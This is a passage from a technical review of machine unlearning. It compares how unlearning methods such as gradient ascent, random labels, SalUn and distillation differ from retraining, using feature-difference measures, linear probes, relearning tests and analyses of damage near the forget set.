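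$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,\varepsilon - \varepsilon\,(1 - \varepsilon) = 0.$$

The two groups cancel exactly, so a network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. Without the forget set, nothing cancels, so the retrained network learns both the shortcut and the product.

The product even overtakes the shortcut in the end. The network adds a linear term for the shortcut to two squared terms that can represent the product. The weights in the squared terms start at a small size $\delta$. Let $H$ be the probability that the network gives to the wrong label, accumulated over the whole of training. Solving the training equations for the retrained network gives

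$$y f = c^2 H + \varepsilon\, \delta^2 \sinh(2 \varepsilon H).$$

The first part comes from the shortcut and grows in proportion to $H$. The second comes from the product and eventually grows exponentially, because the weights that produce it grow faster the larger they are. The retrained network keeps the shortcut, but the shortcut's share of the output shrinks towards zero.

This can take a very long time. With $c = 1$, $\delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two parts are equal only when each has reached about 32. By then the network gives the wrong label a probability of around $10^{-28}$, and any real training run would have stopped long before. With a weaker shortcut, $c = 0.1$, the product leads from the start. The proof that the shortcut fades away therefore describes a limit that real training may never approach. The result that the product appears is more robust, because the product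 begins to appear at the first training step, while the original network never learns it.

Cutting weights out of the original network cannot produce the missing feature, because the two squared terms remain identical throughout the original training and neither depends on $z_1 z_2$. Unlearning by further training may not produce it in the right proportion either. If the network is trained on random labels for the forget set, the ratio of the shortcut's strength to the product's tends to $(1 - \varepsilon)/(2\varepsilon)$, with or without ordinary training on the retain set. For a forget set of 1%, this limit is 49.5, whereas under retraining the ratio tends to zero.

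Gradient ascent does better because the product has the wrong sign in the forget set, so raising the loss there teaches the network the right sign. But if the shortcut is strong enough or $\delta$ is small enough, reaching the retrained balance takes nearly as long as retraining, because ascent has to undo the shortcut using the same tiny gradients that built it.

### Equal outputs from different features

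Equal outputs do not prove that two networks match. Suppose that for some input, one network has a feature value of 1 and an output weight of 2, while another has a feature value of 2 and an output weight of 1. Both output 2. One training step on the output weight alone, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a loss gradient of 1 with respect to the output, lowers each weight by 0.1 times the feature value, so the outputs become 1.9 and 1.6.

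Dolgova and colleagues prove a general version of this for networks with many features. If two networks agree on every input but have different inner products between the representations of those inputs, a single step on their output layers can make them disagree.

To compare real networks, they train each kind 20 times and find the main directions along which the last hidden layer varies. Directions that respond alike to the same pictures count as one feature $t$, with an average strength $w_t$. Each feature also gets a penalty $d_t$, which is 0 if another set of networks contains a clear match and approaches 1 if it contains nothing similar. The share of the features that is missing is

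$$D = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t w_t^2\, d_t^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}}.$$

For two features of strength 3 and 1, the measure is 0.32 if only the weaker one is lost and 0.95 if only the stronger one is lost. The measure is lenient, because a match in any one of the 20 networks is enough and differences in strength don't count once two features match.

### Eight methods compared with retraining

Dolgova and colleagues trained ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, on CIFAR-100. They used eight unlearning methods to remove one class from each of the dataset's 20 broader categories, or 20% of the training data. To test transfer, they froze each network's internal representations and trained a new output layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower.

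| Network | How it forgets | Missing retrained features | Flower accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | trains without the data | 0.000 | 90.29% |
| Original | does not forget | 0.049 | 89.71% |
| Influence Unlearning | estimates the retrained weights with an influence function | 0.050 | 89.69% |
| Representation Unlearning | changes the internal representations directly | 0.079 | 85.61% |
| Local Teacher Distillation | imitates a small network trained on similar retained examples | 0.099 | 85.49% |
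| SalUn | trains on random labels, changing only the most relevant weights | 0.134 | 80.40% |
| Fine-tuning | continues training on the retain set | 0.139 | 79.62% |
| NegGrad+ | combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 0.144 | 84.44% |
| AMUN | uses adversarial examples | 0.151 | 78.00% |
| Random labels | trains on random labels for the forget set | 0.160 | 75.46% |

Across the eight methods, networks missing more features tend to have lower flower accuracy (correlation −0.89). NegGrad+ is the main exception. It lacks more of the retrained network's features than SalUn or fine-tuning, but its transfer accuracy on flowers is four to five points higher.

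Flower accuracy can reveal damage to the network, but it doesn't measure whether a method made the network forget anything, so a method can pass the test by changing nothing. Influence Unlearning comes first because it hardly changes the network, and both of its figures are almost identical to the original network's. The original network also lacks fewer of the retrained network's features than any of the unlearned networks do, so on flowers every method left the network further from the retrained one than it was before unlearning.

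A relearning test can identify unlearning methods that remove too little. Dolgova and colleagues trained a new output layer on the retain set and half of the forget set, then tested it on the whole forget set. The original network and Influence Unlearning formed a separate group, which is consistent with their having kept the features needed to recover the forgotten classes. Among the other seven methods, those whose features differed more from the retrained network's also differed more in accuracy, though not all in the same direction. On the forget set, none of the eight methods produced features close to the retrained network's. Some barely changed the original features, while others changed them a lot without bringing them closer to the retrained ones.

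Dolgova and colleagues also tried to show that the missing features cause the differences. Adding the missing features from the retrained network to SalUn's representations restored most of the lost flower accuracy, but adding random features did not. The original network recognises flowers almost as well as the retrained one, so adding its features instead would show whether the recovery depends on the features that retraining selects or whether any useful features could replace those SalUn had lost.

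### What a new output layer can recover

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* looks for remnants of forgotten classes by training a linear probe on the last hidden layer. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten classes, first for the network's own output and then for the probe:

| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% / 94.0% | 74.4% / 75.0% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
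| Retrained | 0.0% / 77.4% | 0.0% / 85.2% | 0.0% / 30.4% |
| Random labels | 0.0% / 92.5% | 0.0% / 79.0% | 1.0% / 57.8% |
| SalUn | 0.0% / 92.6% | 0.0% / 77.8% | 3.4% / 56.5% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% / 67.1% | 0.0% / 67.2% | 0.0% / 54.7% |

Most of the forgetting at the output comes from the last layer. That layer has a list of weights for each class, and an image scores highly for a class if its representation points in the same direction as the class's weights. After unlearning, the weights for the forgotten class no longer point towards the representations of that class's images. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* proves that, under idealised assumptions, gradient ascent makes them point in exactly the opposite direction.

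Changing only the last layer can make a network appear to have forgotten a class. When the researchers restricted NegGrad+ to that layer on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 0% on the forgotten class and stayed at 93.1% on the others. The earlier layers did not change, so the edit removed nothing from the internal representations.

Even in retrained networks, which had never seen the forgotten class, probes identified it 77.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 85.2% on CIFAR-100. Features learned from other classes can separate a new class too, and the probe learns the new class from labelled examples. A successful probe is therefore evidence that unlearning left something behind only if it does better on the unlearned network than on the retrained one. For random labels, it does better by 15 points on CIFAR-10 but no better on a single CIFAR-100 class. With 20 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, all three methods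 in the table exceed the retrained network by 24 to 27 points, the clearest sign that they kept information about the forgotten classes. A linear probe can also miss information in a non-linear form, as it can after erasure.

The researchers propose tying each class's output weights to the average representation of its images, so that the last layer's weights can't just turn away from that representation. Combined with UNSIR, another unlearning method, this lowers the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31.2%. They treat this result as better than retraining, and it may be for someone who wants a class to be hard to recover. But it is a worse stand-in for a network that never saw the class, because the class would be easy to learn from such a network.

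### How quickly the knowledge returns

Another test is to train the network further, since it should regain knowledge faster if it never fully lost it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) runs this test on two-layer networks small enough for a person to read the knowledge from the weights. Each network takes a list of true-or-false inputs and learns whether at least one of several clauses holds. A clause might require inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 all to be true. Some neurons have large positive weights on the inputs of a particular clause, so the clause is visible in the weight matrix.

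They removed one clause in three ways. Gradient ascent raised the loss on examples of the clause. The task-vector method trained a copy of the network further on the clause, then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original weights. Distillation trained a new network to imitate the old one on data without the clause. They then trained each network for up to 60 more epochs, or passes through the data, and recorded when it again recognised 80% of the cases that satisfied the missing clause. The table gives the median number of epochs:

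| Method | Training on the missing clause | Training on all clauses | Training on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% never recovered) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 17 | never | never |

The result for other clauses is the most informative, because that training data contained no examples of the missing clause. The clause could return because gradient ascent had barely changed the direction of the weights that encode it. The cosine distance between their directions before and after was at most 0.002, yet this change was enough to stop the network from recognising the clause.

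The distilled network, which had never trained on the clause, is also a rough control. It needed 17 epochs to learn the clause from examples, compared with 7 after gradient ascent and 10 after the task-vector method. Fast relearning means little without such a comparison, since any network can learn a clause from enough examples.

The recovery measure counts only correct "true" answers, so a network that had started to answer "true" to nearly everything would also pass. The distilled network never recovered on the other clauses, which makes this less likely, but counting its incorrect "true" answers would show whether it happened.

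Kodama and colleagues conclude that further training reverses the removal. For each neuron and clause, they compared the weight change during recovery with the change that would restore the original weights, and found that nearly all of the recovery lay along the same line as the restoring change. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the inputs in a clause are interchangeable. Almost any training will probably shift their weights by similar amounts, and two such shifts lie along the same line whatever caused them. The measure also ignores whether the weights moved towards their original values or away from them. The figures were nearly as high for clauses that had not been removed.

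*An Illusion of Unlearning?* cites a similar recovery in image generators, where training on seemingly unrelated pictures brought back erased content. If a skill returns without any examples of it, the earlier drop in performance showed that an edit could suppress the skill, not how the network would perform without it.

### Damage close to the forget set

Unlearning can also remove too much, and the usual checks may not notice. In their experiment with couches, Dolgova and Stich compared several unlearning methods with the network that they had retrained on the other half of the couches:

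| Network | All test pictures | Couches in the test set | Couches kept in training | Deleted couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 72.1% | 49.6% | 99.7% | 47.4% |
| Influence Unlearning | 71.5% | 32.0% | 74.6% | 70.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 69.6% | 31.0% | 66.6% | 68.6% |
| Random labels | 67.9% | 50.2% | 88.2% | 73.2% |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 70.8% | 43.0% | 97.4% | 53.4% |

Influence Unlearning is only 0.6 points below retraining on the whole test set, but 17.6 points below on new pictures of couches. Couches are one class in a hundred, so the larger gap lowers the overall figure by less than 0.2 points.

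After gradient ascent, the network recognised too many of the couch pictures it was meant to forget and too few of those it was meant to keep. Its accuracy was about the same on both, so gradient ascent had partly removed the concept of a couch instead of undoing the training on particular pictures.

Dolgova and Stich explain the pattern with linear regression. Suppose gradient ascent removes one example with features $x_f$. For a retained example with features $x_q$, the extra squared error compared with retraining is approximately

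$$C\, \langle x_q, x_f \rangle^2,$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $x_q$. If all the feature lists have length 1, an example with an overlap of 0.9 suffers 81 times as much extra error as one with an overlap of 0.1. A control on distant data can therefore come out clean while nearby knowledge is badly damaged. Someone who unlearns addition and then tests the model on French history will learn almost nothing about what happened to subtraction. FUR's specificity test has this weakness to some extent, because other questions from the same set may have little to do with the unlearned sentence.

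Further training on the retain set repairs only part of the damage. For random labels in a simple classifier, Dolgova and Stich prove that such training can make the network agree with a retrained one on the retained examples, but not on new inputs that resemble the forget set. High accuracy on the retain set therefore does not guarantee agreement on other inputs.

Deviations are more concentrated near the forget set for some methods than for others. Unlearning with random labels lost 4.2 points on the whole test set but none on new pictures of couches. But when Dolgova and Stich sorted the pictures by similarity to the forget set, they found larger deviations near it in both the training and the test data.

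Local Teacher Distillation, an unlearning method, trains a small teacher network on the retained pictures most similar to the forget set, then uses its predictions as the new targets for the deleted pictures. Using similar pictures brought the result closer to retraining than using random ones. Accuracy on the deleted couches was 53.4% with teachers trained on similar pictures and 20.0% with teachers trained on random retained pictures, compared with 47.4% after retraining.

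Damage to similar skills is a particular problem when unlearning is used to explain a network, because it looks like dependence. If a model gets worse at multiplication after unlearning addition, it may have been using addition to multiply, or the edit may have damaged multiplication because the two skills have similar representations. Unlearning an unrelated forget set, the stricter control for general fragility, can't separate these explanations because it causes damage elsewhere.

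### When one step of gradient ascent is enough

In some settings, a single ascent step provably comes close to retraining. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, start from a known fact about training. When a linear classifier trains for long enough, its weights approach the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. In that direction, the weights are a sum over the training examples,

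$$w = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, x_i,$$

where $\lambda_i \ge 0$ measures how much example $i$ contributes. The gradient of the loss on an example is a multiple of $y_i x_i$, so one ascent step of the right size removes exactly that example's term.

Training a linear classifier on two examples with the label 1, $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0, 1)$, gives weights in the direction $(1, 1)$. Training on $x_1$ alone gives $(1, 0)$. To forget $x_2$, ascent subtracts a multiple of $(0, 1)$ from $(1, 1)$. Subtracting exactly $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 0)$, which matches retraining. Subtracting half as much gives $(1, 0.5)$, which still classifies $x_2$ correctly, and subtracting twice as much gives $(1, -1)$, which misclassifies it. The retrained classifier outputs 0 for $x_2$, which favors neither label, so making the network as wrong as possible about $x_2$ would overshoot.

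Melamed and colleagues extend the argument to two-layer ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. They prove that one ascent step of the right size brings the weights close to a point that nearly satisfies the conditions for the widest margin on the remaining data. The result also covers unlearning several examples at once, with a suitable step size for each. In one artificial dataset with two clusters, the unlearned network still classifies new points correctly with high probability.

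The guarantee for two-layer networks does not ensure that the unlearned network matches a retrained one. Retraining also leads to a point that satisfies these conditions, but a two-layer network may have many such points, and the unlearned network could be near a different one. Melamed and colleagues prove a closer match only for linear classifiers, which have a single solution. In that case, the unlearned weights point in nearly the same direction as the retrained ones.

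The data also have to be almost perpendicular. With $m$ examples of length about 1 and $n$ neurons, the inner product of any two examples can be at most $0.01/(4mn)$. For 1,000 examples and 100 neurons, the limit is 0.000000025, and pictures of the same kind of object overlap far more than that. The condition rules out the close neighbours that were damaged in the couch experiment, so the theorem doesn't conflict with that result.

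The result may hold more widely than the proof. Melamed and colleagues tested their step on ten points in 1,000 dimensions. If such points are random, their inner products are typically around 0.03, well above the proof's limit, which would be 0.00025 even for a single neuron. A step of about the right size still worked best, and much larger or smaller steps made the approximation worse. UNI also takes a single ascent step, but it gives every step the same length and usually applies it to an image outside the training data, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

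### What a network uses and what it would have become

In the construction with the shortcut, setting the shortcut's weight to zero in the original network makes the output zero for every input, so the network can only guess. This shows that the original network relies entirely on the shortcut, but not that a network needs the shortcut to solve the task. After retraining without the forget set, the network would still classify every retained example correctly if the shortcut's weight were deleted, because it would use the product.

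To show what a network uses now, an edit needs to remove the intended knowledge and leave the rest alone, including closely related knowledge. The edited network doesn't need to match a retrained one. Retraining could even mislead, because a retrained network may learn a substitute for whatever is missing. Most experiments that erase a property or cut out weights test what the network uses now. FUR can test only this, because its forget set is a sentence the model wrote itself, and no set of training examples corresponds to it.

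To find out what a network would have become without some of its data, researchers need to either retrain it without that data or use an unlearned network already shown to behave like a retrained one. Leave-out tests of data attribution retrain the network. The experiment on reinventing algorithms is similarly meant to estimate what a model would derive if it had never been trained on Dijkstra's algorithm, but it has no retrained model for comparison.

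Researchers could test this on a small scale by training two models from scratch, one with an algorithm in its training data and one without, and then unlearning the algorithm from the first. If both models then solved the same problems equally often and learned the algorithm equally fast from new examples, an unlearned model would be a reasonable substitute for one that never learned it, at least in that setting.
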